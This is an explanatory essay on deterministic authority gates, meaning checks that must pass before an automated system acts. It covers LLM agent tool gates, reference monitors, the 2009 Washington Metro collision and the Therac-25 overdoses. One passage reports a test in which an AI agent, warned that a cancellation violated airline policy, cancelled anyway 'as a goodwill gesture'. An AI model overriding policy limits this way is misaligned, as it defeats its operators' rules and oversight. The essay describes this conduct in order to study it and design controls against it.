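# Deterministic authority gates: preconditions that must hold before an automated system may act

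## What an authority gate is

An authority gate is a fixed check between whatever proposes an action and whatever carries it out. It allows the action only if stated conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven won't run while its door is open. Some cars have an ignition interlock, which lets the engine start only if the driver blows into a tube and the measured breath alcohol is below a set limit. "Interlock" is the general engineering term for a device that prevents an operation until required conditions hold, and railways, radiotherapy machines, aircraft and trading systems all contain them. More recently, programmers have started putting such checks around agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, for instance to cancel a booking or delete a file.

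The chain has three parts. The proposer, which may be a person, a program or a learned model, requests the action. The actuator, such as a car's starter motor or the database command that marks a booking as cancelled, carries it out. The gate sits between them and either permits the action or blocks it. The gate has to be outside the proposer. A driver who asks himself whether he has had too much to drink is doing something useful, but his check is not a gate because he is also the one who wants to drive.

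Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write the gate for a software agent as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The tool name and arguments come from the agent's tool call, a structured request to run a named operation on given data. The function reads the call and the current records and returns one of two answers, without changing anything or using a language model. If the answer is "reject", the tool never runs and the agent receives a message with the reason, so it can try something else. The same function describes the car if a breath reading replaces the database state.

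The function tests preconditions, which are statements about the world that must be true before anyone may take the action. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) borrows the exact form of its preconditions from Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct. Each tool has a precondition, a function from the recorded state to true or false, and the agent may call the tool only when the result is true. *ToolGate* also checks what the tool returns and adds it to the record only if it has the right form.

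### A gate on "cancel reservation"

τ²-bench is a test environment in which a language model plays an airline's customer-service agent and talks to simulated customers. Its cancellation tool will cancel any reservation that exists, whatever the airline's policy. The policy document itself warns of this twice, as Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, point out. The policy allows a cancellation on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight segment, the cabin is business class, or the customer holds insurance. The gate that Reddy and colleagues built also looks at whether the customer has already flown part of the journey. Simplified a little, the whole thing fits in seven lines:

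```
gate(cancel_reservation, reservation_id):
1  r = record with that id; if there is none           -> BLOCK
2  if any segment of r has status "flown"              -> BLOCK
3  if clock - r.booked_at <= 24 hours                  -> ALLOW
4  if any segment of r has status "airline cancelled"  -> ALLOW
5  if r.cabin = "business"                             -> ALLOW
6  if r.insurance = "yes"                              -> ALLOW
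7  otherwise                                           -> BLOCK
```

Suppose it is 15:00 on 15 May, and a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic-economy ticket that she bought at 18:00 the day before. Line 1 finds the record, line 2 finds no flown segment, and line 3 calculates that 21 hours have passed since booking and allows the cancellation. If she calls four hours later, line 3 calculates 25 hours, lines 4 to 6 don't apply, and line 7 blocks the cancellation. If she insisted that she booked only this morning, or that someone on the phone promised her a refund, the outcome would be the same, because no line uses her statements as input.

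### Making sure nothing goes round it

A correct function is of little use if the action can happen without it. This problem arose early in computer security, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The study set three requirements for this mechanism.

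- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check has escaped it.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for calling the system secure.

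Anderson showed how a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635, failed to meet these demands. A hardware register adequately confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read input or write output, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Even if GCOS III is treated as the gate, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and security testers had already broken into it more than once.

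In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) used the term complete mediation for the requirement that the gate check every attempt at an action, whatever route it takes. The requirement applies during normal running and also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to forget. They were also wary of relying on stored answers. A program that stores an "allow" to save time will go on using it after the facts have changed. In the airline example, an "allow" stored at hour 23 is wrong by hour 25. For the cancellation gate, complete mediation means that no second tool, administrator's console or direct database command can cancel a booking without going through the seven lines.

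Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for what they called fail-safe defaults. A gate should list the grounds for permitting an action and refuse everything else, as line 7 does. They preferred this design because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the programmer forgets one of the four grounds, an entitled customer is refused and complains. If the gate instead lists prohibitions and the programmer forgets one, a forbidden action goes through, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

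Designers must also choose what a gate does when it cannot decide, such as when a record fails to load or a sensor stops working. A fail-closed gate then refuses the action, and a fail-open gate allows it. Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open. If the gate's own code crashes, the system logs the error and runs the call anyway, so that bugs in the gate do not stop legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment that counts completed tasks, but it seems much worse where the action does lasting harm, since a crash would let that action through. Failing closed also has a drawback, because it blocks actions that cannot wait for a software fix, such as braking, as well as those that usually can, such as a cancellation.

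### The sign and the thing itself

None of the seven lines checks the world directly. Line 2 is meant to ensure that the customer hasn't used any part of her ticket, but it reads only a status field. If the airline updates that field only after landing, she can be in the air while the record shows an unflown ticket. The field is a proxy, the measurable sign that a gate tests in place of the precondition. Breath alcohol is also a proxy. The car's precondition is a sober driver, but a sober passenger can blow into the tube for a drunk one.

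Because the proxy and the precondition can come apart, a gate has four possible outcomes, two of them errors.

| | The precondition holds | The precondition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate allows** | Correct permit: she booked 21 hours ago and the record agrees | False permit: her first flight has left, but the record still shows it as unflown |
| **The gate blocks** | False block: she booked 21 hours ago, but the record carries the wrong date | Correct block: she booked 25 hours ago and has no other ground |

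Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower alcohol limit stops more drunk drivers but also strands more sober ones. To reduce both errors, the designer needs a better proxy, or a second one that fails in different cases.

It also matters who supplies the data. If the gate accepts the proposer's own account of the facts, the proposer can in effect approve its own action. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, therefore build the gate's record only from the results of tool calls and what the user types, never from the agent's statements, though a user can also lie. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule to multi-step projects, where a step counts as done only when a receipt shows that it ran, whatever the agent claims. They also tested what happens when the record itself is bad. A scripted agent that made no mistakes completed every test episode under normal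 conditions, but none of 15 behind a module that they had deliberately corrupted.

### Permission and the state of the world

The conditions so far concern the booking, but others concern the person or program making the request. In an airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder, a reservation agent may make reservations and may cancel them for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may do the same and may also print the passenger list for her flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Anderson's reference monitor settles such questions using a table of permissions, which does not record whether a flight has left. The table has users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

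Conditions about permission and conditions about the state of the world fail in different ways. An organisation grants permission, so an up-to-date table of permissions is close to being the fact itself. Its weak point is identity, since the person at the keyboard may not be the person in the table. Anderson assumed that other measures would identify every user correctly. The organisation doesn't decide the state of the world, so somebody or something has to measure it, and the measurement can be late, wrong, or of something slightly different from what the rule was about.

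A gate can test both the proposer's permission and the state of the world. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an owner who wants a file open to its authorised users only on weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00, which adds a condition on the time to a condition on the person. Neither test can replace the other. A customer-service agent needs standing permission to cancel reservations to do its job, and that permission covers the cancellations it should refuse as well as the ones it should make. Most of the problems in the cases that follow come from the state of the world, not from proposers lacking permission.

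### What "deterministic" promises

A gate is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same decision. The current time is one of the inputs, which is why the customer's second call got a different decision. Determinism lets an investigator replay a disputed decision from the log, and lets a tester run thousands of cases before anyone depends on the gate. It also means that a customer who keeps rephrasing her request gets the same answer each time.

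A deterministic gate can still enforce a wrong rule. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate a written policy into gate rules, and the clause telling the agent to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. That included the two look-up tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have started. Human authors make such mistakes too. When Reddy and colleagues audited their own hand-written gates, they found that one of them, on baggage changes, had blocked 42 calls, 40 of which belonged to the correct solution. Such an audit examines only blocked calls, so it can find false blocks but not false permits.

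People sometimes disagree about what the rule is, as with line 2 of the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues included a condition on flown segments, while Zhang and colleagues removed theirs after finding that the benchmark's reference solutions contradict it. Two gates for the same airline can therefore give opposite answers about a part-flown business-class ticket, even though each gate always gives the same answer.

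Nor does determinism make the inputs right. A gate that reads a wrong date will compute the wrong age for the booking every time.

### Instructions, warnings and judges

One alternative to a gate is to tell the model the rules. τ²-bench does this by default, putting the airline's policy in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation begins. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reprints the policy, which includes the 24-hour rule and requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing the booking database. Compliance then depends on the model applying each relevant rule before each change. If it misses one, the tool still runs, no error appears, and the agent may report the job as done.

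A warning at the moment of action is stronger, but it is still a soft block, which the operator can dismiss. Zhang and colleagues tested a warning that returned a forbidden call the first time with the rule attached, then ran the call if the agent sent it again unchanged. In one conversation, the agent acknowledged that the reservation failed the policy, cited a colleague's verbal assurance, and cancelled anyway "as a goodwill gesture". A hard block, which the operator cannot override, would have stopped the cancellation whatever reason the agent gave.

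A second language model can also act as judge, reading the conversation and ruling on each proposed call. This is more flexible than seven lines of code, but the judge's answer may vary from run to run, and nobody can test it completely, so it fails Anderson's requirement for a reference monitor. It is also slower. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such system, *PolicyGuard* (2026), and counted 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations, which took 74% longer on average, while their own gate decided in microseconds.

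The argument for using a judge is that code cannot settle some requirements. *PolicyGuard* divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and classes 29 of them as impossible to check from the call's arguments alone, because they need either the dialogue or an earlier look-up. Gates can still check some of these 29. The seven-line gate does a look-up when it fetches the reservation, and the 24-hour rule is one of the 29 by this definition. Some of the dialogue can also go into the record, such as whether the customer typed "yes".

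A gate can enforce only rules that code can check from the proposed call and the recorded state, which computer scientists call state-decidable rules. "Cancel within 24 hours of booking" is one example. A gate can't enforce a rule that depends on unrecorded information or a judgement about words, such as "Cancel if the customer has a good reason". If somebody first writes down a list of good reasons, the gate can enforce that list.

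## Railway signalling and the Washington Metro collision of 2009

Railways have used authority gates since the nineteenth century. Nearly all the rules these gates enforce are state-decidable, because they concern which way the points are set, which routes are in use and whether a stretch of line is empty. The hard part is measuring these things, especially whether the line is empty.

### How an interlocking clears a signal

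A railway interlocking is the equipment at a junction that keeps a signal at red until the route beyond it is safe to use. A signaller, or a program working through the timetable, proposes the route. Early interlockings were frames of steel bars, cut so that pulling one lever physically stopped the conflicting levers from moving. Relays and then software replaced the bars, but the order of the steps has stayed much the same.

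1. The signaller requests a route from one signal to the next.
2. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is set, meaning one on which another train could meet this one.
3. It moves the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other, unless a train is standing on them.
4. Contacts on the points confirm that the rails have gone all the way across, and a lock holds them there. The command to move is not enough, since a stone may have jammed them halfway.
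5. Train detectors show that every section of the route is empty.
6. The signal clears.

If one of these conditions stops holding while the signal is clear, the signal goes back to red. Engineers call this the closed-loop principle.

In this example, a main line and a branch merge into a single track leading to a platform. Signal 1 stands on the main line and signal 2 on the branch. The junction section contains the points, and the platform section lies beyond it.

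| Condition | To clear signal 1 (main line to platform) | To clear signal 2 (branch to platform) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting route | Branch route not set | Main-line route not set |
| Points | Locked for the main line | Locked for the branch |
| Junction section | Empty | Empty |
| Platform section | Empty | Empty |

Suppose an express is approaching signal 1, which is green, and the signaller requests the branch route for a local train. The main-line route is still set, so the points don't move and signal 2 stays red. The express crosses the junction and stops at the platform. The interlocking can now release the main-line route and lock the points for the branch, but signal 2 stays red until the express has left the platform. If the signaller had cancelled the express's route at the last moment, signal 1 would have gone red at once, but the points would have stayed locked for a set time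 in case the driver couldn't stop.

The interlocking keeps its own record of which routes are set, and the contacts detect the position of the points. Checking that a section is empty requires a way to detect a train anywhere along hundreds of feet of track.

### The track circuit

The usual detector is the track circuit. In the simplest version, insulation separates the rails of each section from those of its neighbours. A battery is connected to the two rails at one end of the section, and a relay, an electrically operated switch, is connected to them at the other. Current flows along one rail, through the relay's coil and back along the other rail. This magnetises the coil, which holds up a metal arm to indicate that the section is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit. Too little current then reaches the coil to hold up the arm, so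 the arm drops, indicating that the section is occupied.

In a track circuit, a broken wire drops the arm, so the section reads as "occupied". A flat battery or a burnt-out coil has the same effect, as does, often, a rail that has snapped through. Each of these faults produces a false block, which delays trains but does not send one into an occupied section. If the system instead used a trackside switch that sent a current when a train pressed on it, a broken wire would look the same as an empty track. Track circuits are fail-safe because the reading that permits movement requires a complete, powered circuit, and most faults take power away. This works on railways because a stopped train is usually a safe one. That is not true of every machine, and false blocks have caused accidents to aircraft.

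Some faults can still hold the arm up while a train is there. Railway engineers call these wrong-side failures. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels, so that the axles no longer short the circuit. The arm can stick. Current can also reach the coil by some path other than the rails, which is what happened in Washington.

### The collision near Fort Totten

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) runs Metrorail, whose gate gives each train a speed limit instead of a red or green light. Trackside equipment calculates the limit based on which track circuits ahead are occupied, and sends it to the train through the rails. The train cannot normally exceed the limit, and control centre staff cannot change it. If no limit arrives, the train's equipment sets the limit to 0 mph, so the gate fails closed. The trackside equipment sends limits only into circuits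 that register as occupied, since only a train can use them.

Each circuit had a transmitter instead of a battery. The transmitter sent a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end checked the signal's strength and coding before powering the relay. The transmitters and receivers were electronic modules mounted on shared metal racks in a room at the nearest station.

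The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collision to a faulty track circuit in its report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The circuit, B2-304, was 738 feet long and about half a mile north of Fort Totten station. Its transmitter was producing unintended bursts of signal, called parasitic oscillation, which travelled to the receiver through the metal of the rack, bypassing the rails. The genuine coded signal drove these bursts, so they matched its timing and passed the receiver's check. The relay's arm could therefore stay up even with a train standing on the track.

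On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, train 214 was following another train towards Fort Totten. Its operator was driving by hand, against the rush-hour rules, and entered track circuit B2-304 at about 25 mph, well under his limit of 45. Once the whole train was inside, the circuit read as empty and the train no longer received a speed command. Its speed limit therefore fell to 0 mph, and the six-car train, roughly 450 feet long, stopped entirely within the faulty circuit. The operator assumed he was waiting for the train in front.

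Behind train 214, train 112 was running in automatic mode. Its speed limit had dropped to 0 mph at 4:56:41 pm, while the system could still detect train 214, and the NTSB calculated that train 112 stopped at about 4:57:03. At 4:57:20 its limit returned to 55 mph and it began to accelerate. The line curves there, and the operator could not see the whole rear of train 214 until she was 470 feet away. If she had braked at that instant, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph. She pressed the emergency brake, but the trains collided at about 4:58. The NTSB report estimates the collision speed at 49 mph from the damage to the cars, and elsewhere gives it as "at least 44 mph".

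The collision killed nine people: the operator of train 112 and eight passengers in its leading car. Emergency services took 52 people to hospital, two of them with critical injuries. The rear of train 214 penetrated the leading car and destroyed 63 feet of its interior, about 84% of the car's length. The car was of Metrorail's oldest type, which the NTSB had told WMATA in 2006 to retire early or strengthen.

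When investigators examined the equipment at Fort Totten, both trains were still lying on B2-304 and the relay was still indicating an empty track.

The same false reading had produced a false block for train 214 and a false permit for train 112. Cutting the speed limit to 0 mph, a sensible precaution for a train that has lost its signal, had stopped train 214 where the system could not detect it. Over the previous five days, circuit B2-304 had failed to detect almost every train. Those trains had also lost their speed limits, but they were moving fast enough to coast into the next circuit, where the system detected them again and they continued. Their operators did not report the losses because brief ones were common.

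### What earlier tests and warnings had shown

The problem began on 17 June, when a crew replaced one of the devices that connect B2-304's electronics to the rails. To make the relay lift, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within the permitted range. In the NTSB's later tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55% but not at 30% or 60%, so checking the power against its limits could not have revealed the fault.

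Technicians test a track circuit by laying a shunt, a conductor that imitates an axle, across the rails and checking that the relay drops. The crew leader said she had placed a shunt at three points and the circuit had detected it each time. But the circuit was flickering between "occupied" and "empty" so much with no train near it that the recorded data could not confirm her account. She and her crew watched two trains pass and noticed no problem, although, according to the data, the circuit missed the first. She reported the flickering, and the maintenance desk opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. Her supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains."

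A second crew came soon afterwards on a routine inspection. They placed a single shunt near the transmitter end, as their written instructions required, and the circuit passed. After the collision, investigators found that B2-304 reliably detected a shunt at the end the crew had tested, but detected one only intermittently at the receiver end and not at all in the middle.

WMATA had learned four years earlier that this test was too weak. In June 2005, a track circuit in the tunnel near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. Both times the operator of the following train saw the danger and braked by hand. One estimated that he had stopped 50 feet short, the other 20. WMATA's engineers replaced every component of the circuit but never established the cause. They issued a bulletin requiring a shunt in the middle as well, and wrote a program to search the recorded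 data for trains that circuits had failed to detect. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew of the new test, and WMATA could find no records of the monthly searches the engineers had recommended. One engineer had kept the old Rosslyn modules in his office. When investigators had them tested, they showed the same kind of oscillation as those at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988.

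The NTSB concluded that shunts in the right places would have revealed the fault in circuit B2-304 in time. This is probably right, given how plainly the circuit failed in the middle afterwards, but it means discounting the crew leader's account of three successful tests. Between December 2007 and April 2009, crews also worked repeatedly on another circuit near Fort Totten, B1-245, changing its parts, adjusting it and recording that it had passed. It kept failing to detect trains until WMATA replaced its modules in August 2009. The records don't show where those crews placed their shunts. They may have been repeating the weak test, or the fault may have been intermittent.

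The control centre also had software that raised an alarm when a circuit seemed to be wrongly empty or wrongly occupied. It did so about 8,000 times a week on a network of roughly 3,000 circuits. WMATA classed these alarms as minor, so they cleared themselves after 60 seconds if nobody responded. Flickering circuits also put more than 1,000 phantom trains a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train that had shown no trace for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm, and it treated real trains that had vanished the same way. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice such a disappearance. False "occupied" readings had posed little danger at the track, but they made up most of the alarms that controllers would have had to search to find a dangerous "empty" reading.

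### Sound logic and a false reading

The investigators tested 15 safety-critical relays, including the one for B2-304, and all worked within specification. The speed calculation was also correct, since 55 mph is the proper limit for a train with enough empty track ahead. The logic worked as designed, but its input falsely indicated that the track ahead was empty.

The designers chose to base the calculation only on current circuit readings, not earlier ones. An empty circuit and a circuit with an undetected train in it give the same current reading, so no rule based on that reading alone can distinguish them. The recorded data were enough to show that train 214 was still in B2-304, because it had entered that circuit and had not appeared in the next one.

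Fail-safe design also depends on someone anticipating the fault. A 1980 study for WMATA traced the events that could lead to a collision, but it left out failures of the train-control components. The manufacturer knew that its amplifiers could oscillate and considered this harmless because no case had ever affected train detection. The fault also extended beyond a single module. An NTSB advisory from July 2009 reported that the first two replacement modules at Fort Totten showed similar anomalies. Late that year, technicians tested 1,482 circuits across the network and found 82 with oscillation in both transmitter and receiver, though WMATA judged it strong enough to need correction in only eight.

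Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to analyse its track data in real time, so that the loss of a train would raise an alert and lead staff to stop or slow the traffic. Its final report, a year later, recommended that WMATA:

- permanently remove every module of that generation, and test the others for oscillation on a regular schedule
- analyse every foreseeable way in which the system could lose a train, including cable faults and corrugated rails, which can create false signals through electrical arcing under a moving train
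- replace the oldest cars as soon as possible.

The report also recommended that Alstom, which had taken over the manufacturer, write maintenance guidelines for detecting the fault, and that six other transit systems with similar equipment check that equipment.

WMATA immediately had operators drive every train by hand. Human attention had saved the trains at Rosslyn, and manual driving put more of it on the track, but the speed limits still came from the same track circuits. On a curve like the one at Fort Totten, an operator who trusted a 55 mph limit would have seen the stopped train too late.

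### Other ways to detect a train

Axle counters do not rely on the rails' electrical behaviour. A sensor at each end of a section counts the wheels that pass, and the system treats the section as empty when as many have left as entered. Because the system stores the count, it would have kept train 214 on record, with 24 axles in and none out, however long the train stood there. But an axle counter cannot detect a broken rail, or a maintenance vehicle that workers have lifted onto the track between the sensors. Somebody must also reset the count to zero after a power failure or a miscount. If a train is in the section at that moment, the system will treat the occupied section as empty. Some railways therefore send the first train through slowly after a reset.

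A loss-of-detection alarm checks track-circuit data for impossible movements. WMATA's program used the rule that a four-car train cannot clear a circuit within three seconds of entering the next one. Four cars are about 300 feet long and take about three and a half seconds to pass a point at the Red Line's limit of 59 mph. If the circuit reads as empty sooner than that, it has probably lost the train. The rule cannot detect a train that stops inside the faulty circuit, as train 214 did, because it applies only after a train reaches the next circuit. After the collision, WMATA ran the program twice a day and began work on a version that would email an engineer within minutes. That would have been too slow for train 112, which received its new speed limit 48 seconds before the impact. But the data from trains over the previous five days should have given ample warning if somebody had been checking.

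Trains can also report their own positions. On lines with this equipment, each train measures how far it has travelled, corrects the figure at fixed markers beside the track, and sends it by radio. A false signal in a track circuit does not affect these reports. But they do not cover vehicles without a working radio, and they can miss cars that have broken away from the back of a train unless something on board confirms that the train is complete. When a train's reports stop, the control system has to keep treating the track around its last known position as occupied.

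Axle counters or position reports can serve as a second detector alongside track circuits. A second track circuit might not have helped at Fort Totten, because the false signal spread through a shared rack and power supply, and a backup made from the same modules could have had the same fault. Where two detectors disagree, the cautious rule is to treat the section as occupied if either one indicates a train. This rule stops more trains unnecessarily, and somebody then has to get them moving. On Metrorail, an operator in manual mode whose speed limit read 0 mph could proceed at up to 14 mph with the control centre's permission, relying on the controller's judgement and on what he could see ahead.

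## The Therac-25: a safety check moved into software

A backup detector that shares a rack with the first one can fail along with it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had a more serious form of this weakness because a single program both set up the machine and checked the set-up. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), claimed the software design was proprietary, so Leveson and Turner inferred the faults largely from the company's descriptions of its repairs.

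### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient with the electrons directly, using scanning magnets to spread the beam to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

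All this equipment sat on a turntable. One position put the scanning magnets in the beam's path, and another put the target and flattener there. A third, the field-light position, used a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would strike. The precondition for firing the high-current beam was that the target and flattener were in its path. The computer read the turntable's position from three small switches.

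AECL's earlier Therac-20, built with the French company CGR, also had two modes and a computer, but the computer only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored beam scanning, and mechanical interlocks checked the rest of the machine. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. The Therac-25's program moved the turntable, read the switches and determined whether the beam could fire.

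AECL analysed the new machine's safety in 1983 but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

### Editing within eight seconds

Operators typed each prescription at a console outside the treatment room. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators sometimes typed "x" out of habit, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and went back to change it to "e". Several tasks within the program ran side by side and exchanged data through shared memory, so a quick correction could go wrong.

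1. The operator types "x" and moves down to the last line of the screen. The keyboard task records that data entry is complete.
2. The set-up task reads "X-ray" and loads the settings for the high-current beam. It then starts adjusting the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. Before the eight seconds are up, the operator moves the cursor back, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the last line.
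4. Another task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The set-up task should now start again, but because of a coding error it looks for edits only at the beginning of the magnet adjustment. It misses the change, finds data entry marked as complete, and moves on.
6. The screen shows electron mode and "beam ready". The turntable is in position for electrons, while the beam has the settings for X-rays. No part of the program compares the two.

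This happened to two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In the first case, the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. The reading was low because the intense beam had overloaded the ion chambers, detectors that measure radiation by the electric charge it releases. The operator saw what looked like an underdose and pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was already getting up to find help when the machine delivered a second burst.

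The machine had classed the stop as a "treatment pause", which an operator could dismiss five times before having to reset the machine. Pauses were common and had always seemed harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. As on the Metrorail, false alarms were so frequent that people had learned to carry on.

### A counter that returned to zero

The other known fault involved the field-light position. After lining up the patient, the operator gave a "set" command, which was supposed to move the turntable to the treatment position. A routine called Set-Up Test ran repeatedly until everything was ready. The program checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte variable, Class3, was not zero. Set-Up Test should have stored a fixed non-zero number in Class3, but it added 1 on every pass.

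A byte has eight binary digits, so it can hold 2⁸ = 256 values, from 0 to 255. In binary, 255 is 11111111. Adding 1 gives 100000000, which has nine digits, and the byte keeps only the last eight, all of them zeros. So if the count starts at zero, its value after pass *n* is the remainder when *n* is divided by 256.

| Pass | Value of Class3 | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
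| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

Set-Up Test ran several hundred times during a typical set-up, so the zero was not rare. The program started its tasks every 0.1 seconds. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the program skipped the check for a tenth of a second every 25.6 seconds. An operator who gave the "set" command at that moment could fire the full X-ray-strength beam with the turntable still in the field-light position, where only the mirror stood in the beam's path.

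If the command came at a random moment, the chance of hitting the zero would be 1 in 256, and an accident would be more likely than not after 178 such commands. The real risk must have been much lower, since eleven machines in regular use would otherwise have injured far more people. Some other condition probably had to occur at the same time. Because the fault was so rare, it was very hard to find by testing.

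Using zero as the value that allowed treatment made matters worse, because an overflow set Class3 to zero. Most faults in a track circuit, by contrast, stop the trains.

### Six overdoses and the first explanations

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad was then the unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates because clinics that later simulated the faults measured widely varying amounts.

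| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's first explanation | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The beam could not have gone unscanned | Lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty turntable switch | Died of her cancer that November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
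| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower | No malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury | Needed skin grafts; left with minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical fault | Died from the overdose five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | About 25,000 | At first could not reproduce the fault | Died from the overdose three weeks later |
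| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Found no hardware fault, then a software fault | Already terminally ill; died in April from complications related to the overdose |

AECL's engineers never reproduced the switch failure they suspected at Hamilton. They redesigned the switches anyway and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When the first Yakima patient developed striped burns, the hospital's staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. They had ruled out the accelerator partly because of AECL's figure. AECL also told them in writing that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one at Hamilton the previous summer.

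Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, found the editing fault by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them that speed mattered.

The editing fault explains both Tyler accidents, and the counter fault explains the second Yakima accident. Nobody has established the cause of the other three. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, which would mean AECL had spent its effort on switches that were working.

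### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the editing fault on his Therac-20. Students trained on the machine, and whenever a new class began, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that certain unusual ways of editing the settings caused this, and he traced the failures to the same software error. AECL had built the Therac-25's program partly from Therac-20 routines.

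The same software error occurred on the Therac-20, but separate circuits monitoring the beam kept it from turning on. The fault blew some fuses at the centre and, as far as anyone knows, never hurt a patient. The Therac-20's clean record was therefore evidence that its circuits worked, but little evidence that its program was safe. Leveson (2017) concludes more generally in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only within a particular system, so code that did no harm in one machine may kill people in another.

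The blown fuses were also a warning. Each one meant that the gate had blocked something dangerous, but for years the centre's staff treated them as a nuisance. If someone had asked what the circuits were blocking, they might have found the fault before it reached a machine without those circuits.

### What AECL changed

AECL's first remedy, in April 1986, was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and fix the key's contacts open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and declared the machine defective.

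In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended that a device independent of the computer check the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request over the next few months, but AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted every dose-rate malfunction to force a full reset. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

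After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that nobody could rely on software alone to keep the machine safe. In February 1987, the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with it. The final plan of corrections, that July, included:

- repairs to the editing and counter faults, along with more than 20 other software changes
- a potentiometer, a sensor that measures how far the turntable has turned, so that operators could see its exact position
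- a block on the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions
- an interlock that allowed X-ray mode only with the target and flattener in place
- a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse
- a full stop after any dose-measurement fault, with all settings to be entered again.

The old program shut off the beam only after three high readings. These took 0.3 seconds, long enough at Tyler to deliver a fatal dose.

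AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code that controlled the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no wrong path through the routines for scanning and energy selection, but they were too complex for him or her to be confident in them. AECL therefore gave both functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

### What the gate must not share

A gate that shares parts with the system it guards can fail at the moment that system becomes dangerous. On the Therac-25, the code that prepared the beam and the code that checked it belonged to the same program, and the program's tasks overwrote variables in shared memory. Anderson's reference monitor had to be tamper-proof against hostile users. A gate needs the same protection against errors in the rest of the system, even when nobody is attacking it, as was the case with the Therac-25.

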